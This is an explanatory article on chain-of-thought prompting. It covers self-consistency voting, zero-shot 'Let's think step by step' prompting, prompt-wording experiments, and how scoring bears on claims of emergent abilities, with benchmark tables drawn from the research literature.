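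On some tasks, writing out the steps improved accuracy only when the answer was chosen by majority vote, a method called self-consistency. In e-SNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. PaLM scored 85.8% when it answered directly, 81.0% with a greedy chain of thought, and 88.4% with self-consistency. A researcher who had tried only greedy decoding would have concluded that chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy on this task.

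### Counting votes or weighting them

It seems wasteful to count a solution the model found very likely the same as one it found unlikely. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of using these probabilities with PaLM on GSM8K:

| Rule for choosing the answer | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| One greedy solution | 56.5 |
| One vote per solution | 74.4 |
| Sum of length-adjusted probabilities | 74.1 |
| Sum of raw probabilities | 59.9 |
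| Average of raw probabilities | 56.3 |
| Average of length-adjusted probabilities | 22.1 |

The raw probability of a solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities. It varies widely and tends to be higher for short solutions, so one or two solutions can outweigh all the rest. The length adjustment replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The adjusted values were nearly the same for every solution, right or wrong, so summing them gives almost the same result as counting. Averaging them works very badly because it discards the count. An answer that came up once can then beat one that came up 30 times if its only solution has a slightly higher adjusted probability.

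Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tested weighted voting on reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without being asked. Weighting each vote by the model's average confidence again changed almost nothing. With 512 samples, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 97.1% on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, against 97.0% for a plain count. Keeping only the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence near the end raised the score to 99.9%. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the same filter lowered the score from 92.9% to 88.9%, so it does not reliably improve on a plain count.

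### From one sample to forty

Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples. On LaMDA and PaLM it rose quickly over the first few samples and more slowly after that. For UL2 the paper gives numbers for part of the curve, here on MultiArith and on AQuA, the multiple-choice algebra problems that Ling and colleagues had collected in 2017:

| UL2 20B | Greedy | 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples | 40 samples |
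|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (%) | 23.6 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 25.3 | 26.9 |
| MultiArith (%) | 10.7 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 15.0 |

A single sampled solution is worse than the greedy one, since sampling sometimes picks a poor token, so the vote has to make up this loss before it improves on the greedy solution. The researchers recommend 5 or 10 samples to get most of the benefit. That fits the AQuA results fairly well, but on MultiArith about half of UL2's improvement over one sample came after the tenth.

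Switching from direct answers to written steps raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 17.9% to 56.5% with one solution per problem. This gain was much more abrupt than the one from voting, because an exemplar either includes steps or doesn't. Voting added another 17.9 points over 39 further samples, and anyone who plotted the first few could see the score rising and reasonably guess the next few.

The gain also depended on what the model wrote. LaMDA rose from 17.1% to 27.7% with steps in ordinary language, but only from 5.0% to 6.5% when the exemplars contained only equations. Wang and colleagues suggest that short equations leave less room for different approaches. The small gain may be due as much to the low starting score, since UL2 started from a similar score and gained little even with full sentences. PaLM gained most when an instruction to reason step by step replaced the exemplars, rising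 from 43.0% to 69.2%.

Generating 40 solutions takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one. For PaLM, most runs over about 1,000 problems took between 2 and 12 hours on 192 of Google's TPU v4 chips, or roughly 400 to 2,300 chip-hours. Reasoning models need even more computation because each solution is so long. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a 512-sample vote raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 but used 100 million extra tokens.

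A program can avoid much of this sampling by stopping once the answers agree. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) cites Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method that does this. The method used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

### Where voting levels off

More samples make the vote a better estimate of the model's most common answer but don't change that answer. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting accuracy converges to a limit that depends only on the model's distribution of answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) identifies this limit as the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

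On a 500-problem subset of MATH, single samples from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, were right about 27% of the time. A majority vote reached 45% by about 64 samples and then barely changed. However, at least one of 256 samples was correct on 88% of the problems. Researchers call this figure coverage, and it is the score a perfect judge of solutions could reach.

The same data support Wang and colleagues' idea that wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Only 20% of the problems had a correct answer in more than half of the samples. So more than half of the voting score came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but where its wrong answers varied so much that the right one was still the most common. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) models voting as harmful whenever a single sample is right less than half the time. That is correct if all the wrong answers are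 the same, but it would be much too pessimistic here.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled far more heavily, drawing 10,000 solutions from Llama-3-8B for each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. They also tried to pick the right solution by voting and with a reward model, a model trained to score outputs. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting misses correct answers that appear only a few times in 10,000 samples, even though they count toward coverage.

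High coverage doesn't always mean that a model can solve the problems. Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% on MATH with one sample to 57% coverage with 10,000. Much of that coverage probably comes from guessing, since many answers are small whole numbers. But when the researchers read 105 of Llama's correct solutions to GSM8K problems, they found sound reasoning in over 90% of them.

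Voting scores can also fall as samples accumulate. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) cites a 2024 explanation by Chen and colleagues that more votes raise accuracy on a benchmark's easy problems but lower it on the hard ones. In an invented test with two possible answers to every problem, suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 45% on the rest. One sample scores 67.5%. Five samples score 69.9%, because the model now gets the easy problems right almost always and has lost only a few points on the hard ones. With 101 samples the score drops to about 58%, and it approaches 50% as more are added.

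Bahuguna checked for this harm on each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Taking a majority vote over 64 samples instead of using one raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3% while its accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions, though it started close to the 25% expected from guessing. Large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses. Wang and colleagues had found that stronger agreement among samples went with higher accuracy on GSM8K, and had suggested using agreement as a measure of confidence. Agreement was a poor measure on these harder questions, because when at least three-quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen was right 52.5% of the time and Llama only 28.6%.

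Majority voting can lower even the average score of very small models. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared greedy decoding with a majority vote over five sampled solutions for two models of at most a billion parameters, each in a full and a compressed version. Voting raised scores by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, the compressed Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 12.5% to 9.5% on MATH problems. That drop is weak evidence by itself, because voting replaced 14 correct answers with wrong ones and corrected 8 wrong ones across 200 problems, a split that chance could easily produce. The more reliable finding is that voting replaced some correct answers with wrong ones in every comparison, on 3% to 10.5% of the problems.

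Strong models on easy tests, by contrast, have little left to gain. Loo reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.6% on MATH problems with 15 samples, and the smaller Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on questions about Wikipedia articles. Since Loo used 250 questions, 0.4 points is one question. Loo had another model choose the answer instead of counting votes, so this is only indirect evidence about self-consistency.

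Harder tests leave more room for voting to raise scores. On HMMT 2025, Fu and colleagues found that a majority vote over 512 sampled solutions raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 78.9% to 92.9%, almost as many points as PaLM gained on grade-school arithmetic in 2022.

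## "Let's think step by step", May 2022

Self-consistency still relied on exemplars, which someone had to write for each kind of task. In May 2022 Kojima and colleagues left the exemplars out and began the model's answer with the sentence "Let's think step by step". With this method, called zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, text-davinci-002 scored 78.7% on MultiArith, up from 17.7% when it answered directly. Its GSM8K score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

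### One question, two calls

Exemplars with written steps get the model to reason before it answers. Each one also ends with "The answer is" and a number, so the model ends its output the same way and a program can find the result. Without exemplars, the model can word its conclusion in any way, so Kojima and colleagues prompt the model twice for each question.

The first call draws out the reasoning with a prompt consisting of "Q:", the question, "A:" and the sentence "Let's think step by step." Because the sentence comes after "A:", it is more like the opening words of an answer, which the model then continues, than an instruction. The continuation is limited to 128 tokens (256 for PaLM).

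The second call extracts the answer. The program joins the first prompt and the model's reasoning, adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and takes the first number in the model's completion. For multiple-choice questions, it adds "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is" instead. This phrase depends on the answer's format, but the sentence that prompts the reasoning is the same for every task.

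One MultiArith problem is to work out how many days Megan's candy will last if she gets 11 pieces from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and eats 8 a day. For the zero-shot baseline, the program puts "The answer (arabic numerals) is" straight after "A:", which leaves the model no room to reason first. text-davinci-002 answered 3 days. It gave the same answer when the prompt included eight standard exemplars. When the answer began with "Let's think step by step", the model wrote that Megan had 16 pieces, enough for one day of 8 and a second day of 8. The program put this text into a second prompt, which the model completed with the correct answer, 2.

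The second call can also recover an answer when the reasoning breaks off. In the problem about Adam's boxes of candy, the model had already worked out that 8 + 20 = 28 when its text stopped mid-sentence, presumably at the token limit, and the second call still returned 28. In another problem, Wendy sells six chocolate bars at $3 each. The model ran out of tokens before it could solve the equation it had started, and then answered $12 instead of $18. A longer limit might have raised the scores a little.

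### Twelve tasks and two ways of asking for the answer

Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on 12 tasks. They ran most of them twice, once with an answer phrase that named the format, such as "(arabic numerals)" or "(Yes or No)", and once with the plain words "the answer is".

| Task | Direct, format named (%) | Direct, plain phrase (%) | With steps, format named (%) | With steps, plain phrase (%) |
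|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 22.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 12.5 | 40.7 | 40.5 |
| AQuA | 22.4 | 22.4 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| SVAMP | 58.8 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| SingleEq | 74.6 | 78.7 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AddSub | 72.2 | 77.0 | 69.6 | 74.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 72.6 | 64.6 | 64.0 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.3 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 | 33.6 | 67.5 | 61.8 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 31.3 | 29.7 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
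| Last letters | – | 0.2 | – | 57.6 |
| Coin flip | 12.8 | 53.8 | 91.4 | 87.8 |

Removing "(arabic numerals)" from the direct prompt raised the MultiArith baseline from 17.7% to 22.7%, a gain of 30 questions out of 600. Scores with written steps hardly changed, so the improvement from writing out steps on MultiArith is about 3.5-fold instead of 4.4-fold, which is still very large.

The phrase matters much more on the yes-or-no tasks. StrategyQA consists of questions such as whether JPEG would be a good format for an image of Leonardo's Vitruvian Man, and guessing should get about half of them right. A score of 12.7% probably means that the model often wrote something the program could not read as yes or no. The baseline was 54.3% with the plain phrase, so the apparent fourfold gain on this task disappears. In the coin flip task, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after four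 people have each either turned it over or left it alone. The baseline also rose to about 50% with the plain phrase, but written steps still added 34 points.

Scores rose by the largest factor on the last-letters task, in which the model must join the last letters of four names, so that "Vinny Landon Miguel Caitlyn" gives "ynln". The model got 0.2% of the 500 questions right when it answered directly, and 57.6% when it first wrote down the letters one by one.

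Written steps did not help everywhere. SingleEq and AddSub contain easier word problems, and Kojima and colleagues expected no gain on them because they need no multi-step calculation. On AddSub the score fell by two or three points with either phrase. That is only nine or ten questions, so the drop could be chance, but one of the printed errors shows how steps can do harm. The question was how much Melanie spent on three video games when she already owned four others. The model correctly added the prices to get $22.58, then subtracted the 4 games she already had and answered $18.58.

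The fall on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, was 4.2 points with one phrase and 8.6 with the other, which is too large to dismiss in this way. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that it would be in a child's room, which is in a house, and chose "house". The reference answer was "child's room". Kojima and colleagues argue that much of this reasoning was sensible even when the final choice was wrong, so the score understates the sentence's benefit. The scoring could also be generous. When the model could not settle on one option, it sometimes listed several, and the program took the first. Of 50 correct answers the researchers read, 22% had faulty reasoning, mostly of this kind.

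### The same sentence on PaLM

Kojima and colleagues also tried the sentence on Google's PaLM 540B, where scores rose from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith, from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K, and from 23.4% to 36.1% on AQuA. These gains suggest that the effect wasn't just a quirk of how OpenAI trained text-davinci-002. The sentence also helped text-davinci-001 and the original GPT-3, though by fewer points on MultiArith.

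PaLM scored 63.1% on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 short word problems, both with and without the sentence. text-davinci-002 had gained only three to five points, so the evidence that the sentence helps on SVAMP is thin, at least with one greedy solution per problem. A majority vote over 40 sampled solutions raised PaLM's score to 80.5%, so the written solutions were of some use.

The sentence made almost no difference to the smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, which went from 2.1% to 2.4% on GSM8K. The 62-billion-parameter version went from 7.0% to 10.5%.

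Kojima and colleagues also broke down the largest PaLM's results on GSM8K by question:

| | Correct with steps | Wrong with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when answering directly | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Wrong when answering directly | 35.3% | 52.1% |

PaLM solved 12.5% of the problems directly, but it got more than a third of those wrong when it wrote out steps. Some of these were not reasoning errors, because PaLM sometimes produced only blank lines after the new sentence. In other cases, the steps led to a wrong answer. In one problem, Marissa has hiked 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours, and the question is how fast she must walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour over the whole trail. PaLM correctly answered 6 when asked directly. When it wrote out steps, it assumed she would walk the rest at 4 miles per hour and concluded that this was the speed she needed.

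### What the exemplars had been adding

By May 2022 researchers already knew that written steps could raise scores on these benchmarks. The surprise was that the model did not need to see any. Wei and colleagues' method was a form of few-shot prompting, and people commonly credited its success to the ability of large models to learn from examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues had reported no zero-shot baseline, as Kojima and colleagues point out, so their results could not show how much the examples contributed. With both kinds of prompt on the same model, the comparison looks like this:

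| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no exemplars | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| 8 standard exemplars | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no exemplars | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| 2 exemplars with steps | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| 8 exemplars with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| 8 exemplars with steps, each beginning with the sentence | 92.8 | 51.5 |

Compared with asking for a direct answer, giving the model eight worked examples raised scores by 75.3 points on MultiArith and 38.3 points on GSM8K. Adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" produced about four-fifths of that gain on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, using two worked examples scored only 0.6 points higher than using the sentence.

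Exemplars still have some advantage, and the model's mistakes suggest one reason. Kojima and colleagues sorted 50 wrong MultiArith answers from the zero-shot method, and in 10% of them the model had taken an unnecessary step. In one problem, a restaurant charges adults $5 and lets children eat free, and the model has to find the bill for a group of 15 that includes 8 children. It worked out that the 7 adults owe $35, then added the 8 children and answered $43. With exemplars, only one of 42 wrong answers had this error. Each exemplar ends once it reaches its result, which may teach the model to do the same.

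Badly matched exemplars can be worse than none. When the researchers put worked CommonsenseQA questions before MultiArith problems, text-davinci-002 scored 27.0%, far below the 78.7% it reached with no exemplars and even below the 33.8% it reached with arithmetic exemplars that lacked steps. In the printed example, the model copies the brevity of the commonsense exemplars and gives a wrong number in a single sentence. The same exemplars lowered the score much less on AQuA, from 33.5% with the sentence alone to 31.9%. AQuA is multiple-choice, like CommonsenseQA, so the answer format matched. Someone who had tried only the mismatched exemplars on MultiArith could have concluded that written steps don't help with arithmetic.

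The discovery came soon after text-davinci-002's release in March 2022. Kojima and colleagues ran their experiments on OpenAI's models in April and May.

### Sixteen ways to begin an answer

To see how much the exact words mattered, Kojima and colleagues replaced the sentence with 15 others and ran each on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. They classed the openings as instructive (encouraging reasoning), misleading (discouraging it or pointing it the wrong way) or irrelevant. Here they are in order of score:

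| Opening of the answer | Class | MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | Instructive | 78.7 |
| First, | Instructive | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | Instructive | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | Instructive | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | Instructive | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | Instructive | 70.3 |
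| Let's think | Instructive | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | Instructive | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | Instructive | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | Misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | Misleading | 18.7 |
| *Direct answer (baseline)* | – | 17.7 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | Irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | Misleading | 16.7 |
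| Abrakadabra! | Irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | Irrelevant | 13.1 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | Misleading | 9.3 |

The scores fall into two groups. All nine instructive openings score between 45.7% and 78.7%, and the other seven score between 9.3% and 18.8%, close to the baseline. The 27-point gap between the groups is more than twice the next-largest gap between neighbouring scores, which is 12.8 points.

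Wording matters a lot within the upper group. "Let's think" scores 21 points less than "Let's think step by step". On the problem about Megan's candy, the model continued "Let's think" with "about this in terms of days" and answered that the candy would last 16 days. But the opening doesn't have to mention thinking. With the single word "First," the model got only eight fewer questions right than with the best sentence. That prompt came from a robotics paper, which used it to make a model list the actions a robot should take. Any phrase that naturally begins a series of steps may work. One example is the instruction that Reynolds and McDonell had published without a score in February 2021, which reached 72.2%.

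The lower group's scores show that the extra call and the extra room are not enough to explain the gain. The model had the same 128 tokens to reason in after "It's a beautiful day." In the printed outputs for Megan's problem, it wrote at most one short sentence after an irrelevant opening. Two of these outputs gave 2.2 days and 2.75 days as the time the candy would last. The second call changed both answers to 2, which counted as correct, so even these low scores are partly due to luck.

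Writing out steps is not sufficient either. The model wrote steps after the opening that combines "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to give an incorrect answer. It concluded that Megan's candy would last 3 days, then labelled that incorrect and gave 4 as the correct answer.

The gap may be wider than it would be in a more natural collection of prompts. The researchers chose the openings to fit three classes, and a sentence that only weakly encourages reasoning might score somewhere in between. They also tested only one model on one benchmark. Within those limits, though, someone rewording an irrelevant opening would have seen scores move by a few points, with nothing to suggest that another kind of opening scored four times as high.

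### An automatic search for a better sentence

In November 2022, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues in Toronto automated the choice of wording. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), they had a language model propose instructions, scored each proposal, and kept the best. To improve on Kojima and colleagues' sentence, they first collected solutions that text-davinci-002 had written after "Let's think step by step" and discarded those with wrong answers. Their program then searched for another opening, also starting with "Let's", that made the remaining solutions as probable as possible.

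The winning sentence began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and added that the purpose was to make sure the answer was right. It raised accuracy on MultiArith from 78.7% to 82.0%, a gain of 20 questions, and on GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%, a gain of about 30. By comparison, the original sentence had added 61 points on MultiArith. The new sentence did better than the original on only six of the 12 tasks. It may also have been slightly fitted to the tasks, since the solutions that guided the search came from them.

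The search was unlikely to find a very different prompt. It could use only openings that began with "Let's", and it favoured those that would produce solutions like the ones it learned from, which had been generated with "Let's think step by step". The small gains therefore suggest that little improvement was left to find among similar prompts on this model, but they are weak evidence about other kinds of prompts.

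Zhou and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off in tests on other tasks. Proposing more instructions helped less and less, and when the program repeatedly rewrote its best candidates, their quality seemed to stabilize after three rounds. Instructions chosen for text-davinci-002 also did much worse on the original GPT-3, and vice versa.

Researchers later proposed other variants. Schulhoff and colleagues list one that asks the model to go through a long text in parts, summarising along the way, and another that asks it to set out its reasoning as a table. All of these prompts ask for written steps, so their value depends on the model not writing steps anyway. By August 2023, ChatGPT already reasoned in writing on some tasks without being told to, and on those tasks *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) found that "Let's think step by step" had no significant effect.

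## How much of the jump came from the prompt, the model and the scoring

Some early users had noticed by July 2020 that GPT-3 seemed able to reason, although people often say that it had this ability from its release that year and nobody noticed. Running the prompts of 2022 on the 2020 model can test whether it had the ability. Kojima and colleagues did this in an appendix, using the MultiArith problems and three generations of OpenAI's largest model.

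### The prompts of 2022 on the model of 2020

| Model | Direct answer, no exemplars (%) | 8 standard exemplars (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) | 8 exemplars with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (original GPT-3) | 3.3 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 33.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

(The paper's main results give 33.8% where this grid has 33.7%, a difference of one question.)

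The original GPT-3 scored more than five times as high when its eight examples included written steps. It could therefore solve many more of these problems than its direct answers suggested. This assumes that the davinci model Kojima and colleagues tested in 2022 was the same as the original 2020 model.

But 44.3% is less than half of what text-davinci-002 scored with the same exemplars. It is also below the best earlier MultiArith result listed by Wang and colleagues, 60.5%, which came from a specialised system that Roy and Roth published in 2015. A researcher who had written these exemplars in 2020 would have found a large improvement over standard prompting, but not a record. If they had tried only the sentence "Let's think step by step", GPT-3 would have got four out of five problems wrong.

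The method would also have failed on the three smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold. Adding steps to the exemplars raised the 6.7-billion-parameter model's score only from 4.0% to 6.3%, and lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 5.2% to 1.8%. So GPT-3 had some hidden ability in 2020, but only at its largest size, and much less than the famous 2022 scores suggest.

### Splitting the gain between prompt and model

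Between the lowest and highest scores with exemplars, 8.1% and 93.0%, both the prompt and the model changed. Written steps added 36.2 points on the original GPT-3 and 59.3 points on text-davinci-002. Changing only the model, with exemplars that had no steps, added 25.6 points. The total of 84.9 points therefore splits as follows:

| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Written steps, on the original GPT-3 | 36.2 |
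| Newer model, with standard exemplars | 25.6 |
| Extra gain that appears only when both change | 23.1 |
| Total | 84.9 |

The last 23.1 points can't be credited to the prompt or the model alone, because they appear only when the two are combined. The prompt's share therefore depends on which model is used to measure it. It adds 59.3 points on the newer model, or 70% of the total, and 36.2 points on the older one, or 43%. Both calculations are correct, so a single figure in an account of 2022 reflects a choice between them.

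The gain from adding "Let's think step by step" depended even more on the newer model. The sentence added 15.7 points on the original GPT-3 and 61.0 on text-davinci-002. Changing the model without adding the sentence gained 14.4 points. Making both changes gained 75.4 points, of which 45.3, or 60%, required both the sentence and the newer model.

These splits are in percentage points, and a different scale can change which model appears to gain more. In relative terms, written steps in the exemplars helped the original GPT-3 more, multiplying its score by 5.5 compared with 2.8 for text-davinci-002. But text-davinci-002 could not have tripled its score, because that would have taken it above 100%. Counting mistakes avoids this problem. Written steps removed about 39% of the original GPT-3's wrong answers and 89% of text-davinci-002's, so by that measure they helped the newer model much more.

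On GSM8K, the clearest evidence that the model mattered comes from two versions of Codex. Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same eight exemplars with reasoning steps and used greedy decoding. code-davinci-001 scored 14.6% and code-davinci-002 scored 60.1%, a gain of 45.5 points with no change of prompt. By comparison, adding reasoning steps to eight exemplars raised text-davinci-002's score by 33.1 points, from 15.6% to 48.7%.

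With chain-of-thought prompting, the older Codex model scored slightly lower than text-davinci-002 did with no written steps. Someone who had tried the method only on that Codex model could easily have decided that it was no use for problems this hard. But Wang and colleagues compared only prompts with steps, so their results can't show how much of the 45.5 points the newer Codex would have gained with direct answers.

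### What OpenAI changed between versions

OpenAI published little about how these models differ. It later listed both code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 in its GPT-3.5 series. *GPT-3.5*, a web page that copies part of OpenAI's index of models, describes the series as trained on a mixture of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. OpenAI described code-davinci-002 as the base model for text-davinci-002.

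OpenAI also outlined its instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model better at following requests. It fine-tuned text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on examples written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Kojima and colleagues cite OpenAI's paper on instruction tuning as evidence that the company had not specially engineered these models for multi-step reasoning. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because text-davinci-002 was trained differently from the models in that paper, which had a further stage of reinforcement learning.

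Instruction tuning probably explains little of the rise with worked exemplars. code-davinci-002 had no instruction tuning, yet with the same eight exemplars it outscored text-davinci-002, by 96.2% to 93.0% on MultiArith and 60.1% to 48.7% on GSM8K. text-davinci-001 was instruction-tuned but scored 7.5 points lower than the original GPT-3 with those exemplars. Instruction tuning may have contributed more to the gain from the sentence "Let's think step by step". With that sentence, text-davinci-001 scored 47.8%, compared with 19.0% for the original GPT-3. Unlike the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, it also did better with the sentence than with worked exemplars.

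Training on code is a plausible cause of the later improvement, since a program sets out a calculation in small, ordered steps, but the evidence is mixed. code-davinci-001 was also a code model, and it scored 59.5% on MultiArith, compared with 44.3% for the original GPT-3, but it still did badly on GSM8K. If code was responsible for the next improvement, the amount or kind of code must have mattered, or something else must have changed too. A model also doesn't need to specialise in code to benefit from written steps. Google's LaMDA, which was trained mainly on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, rose from 7.6% to 51.8% on MultiArith when its exemplars included steps. The role of code remains conjecture without a comparison of two models that differ only in how much code they were trained on.

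The newer models may also have scored higher because they had seen the test problems, or similar ones, in training. MultiArith dates from 2015, so it could have been in the training data of every model in the table. GSM8K was released in October 2021, just after the stated cutoff for GPT-3.5's training data. But OpenAI wrote the problems itself, so it had them before then, and its public description of the training data is too brief to show whether they were included.

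Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the jump. A model that had memorised the answers to MultiArith should have been able to give them directly, but text-davinci-002 did so on only 17.7% of the problems. Kojima and colleagues also report that written steps helped on tasks other than arithmetic. On one such task, last letters, the Codex score rose from 7.8% with code-davinci-001 to 70.4% with code-davinci-002, even though the exemplars used two names and the questions used four. Extra training on arithmetic problems wouldn't obviously help with that task.

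The newer models may still have been trained on more worked solutions of the kind that chain-of-thought prompts ask for, and so become better at writing them. This would help with unfamiliar problems too, and it would fit the many points gained only when both the prompt and the model changed. No one can check this explanation without access to the training data.

### The definition of an emergent ability

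Writing out steps helped large models a great deal but did not help small ones, so researchers began to ask whether large models gain abilities suddenly. The debate started with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. On a graph of performance against scale, performance stays close to random guessing up to some size and then rises well above it. Extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the rise.

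"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also applies the term "emergent" to prompting methods that make no difference, or do harm, until the model is large enough. With LaMDA, chain-of-thought prompting beat standard prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. The paper also lists "Let's think step by step" and self-consistency as emergent.

The model size at which a method starts to work varies, however. On eight-digit addition, a scratchpad helped fine-tuned models with as few as 40 million parameters. For chain-of-thought prompting on word problems, the listed threshold is 68 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many. The task and the training both differ, so a size threshold measured in one setting is a poor guide to another.

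The Word in Context test shows how a failure at one size can mislead. A model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later failed at 62 billion parameters but beat chance at 540 billion without that change.

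### How exact-match scoring can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these sudden rises come from the scoring. Gwern's calculation illustrates the effect for problems in which one wrong step spoils the answer. If a problem takes four steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 13% of the problems (0.6⁴), and one that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 66% (0.9⁴).

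| Chance of getting each step right | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all four right | 0.2% | 2.6% | 13% | 41% | 66% |

On a problem with four steps that must all be correct, raising a model's accuracy at each step from 20% to 40% adds only 2.4 points to its score, while raising it from 60% to 80% adds 28 points. If each larger model in a family improved by the same amount per step, benchmark scores would barely move at first and then climb quickly.

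Schaeffer and colleagues apply this to tokens instead of reasoning steps. In their model, the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss). If mistakes are independent, the probability of getting L tokens right is about that value to the power L. They say that mistakes are not in fact independent, but they find that the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

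A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model that gets each step right 20% of the time solves about one four-step problem in 600, which is easy to mistake for no ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions for two arithmetic tasks, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the same model outputs in two ways. The first required every digit to be correct, and the second counted how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right. On four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, performance rose sharply with model size under the first method but improved smoothly under the second.

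Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, and found that two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it. One was exact match. The other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise. With two options, a model whose probability for the right one rises from 40% to 49% still gets no credit, but at 51% it gets full credit. LaMDA's apparent jumps on some of these tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

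Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They noted that exact match can hide gradual improvement, and they found on six BIG-Bench tasks that the loss was already falling at model sizes where the usual scores were flat. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. The two-option example weakens that reply. Their other reply is stronger, because they could not use the falling loss in small models to predict the size at which the benchmark score would rise.

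### Two prompts on one model

The scoring argument shows that a steep curve can come from small, steady improvements as models get larger. It is much weaker when one model answers the same questions with two prompts and the same program marks the answers, because the gain is then a difference in the number of correct answers rather than the shape of a curve across model sizes.

On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 solved 202 of 600 problems with standard exemplars and 558 with exemplars that included reasoning steps. A more lenient scoring rule could make the difference look smaller, but the second prompt would still have produced 356 more correct answers. If every problem took two equally hard steps, the scores would correspond to getting each step right 58% of the time with the first prompt and 96% with the second. That is still a large improvement, although the calculation is rough because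 a model that answers directly doesn't write any steps.

Scoring can also exaggerate a prompt's effect if the program misreads answers from one prompt more often than answers from the other. This seems to have happened with "Let's think step by step" on StrategyQA, but on MultiArith the wording of the answer phrase changed that prompt's effect by only about four points.

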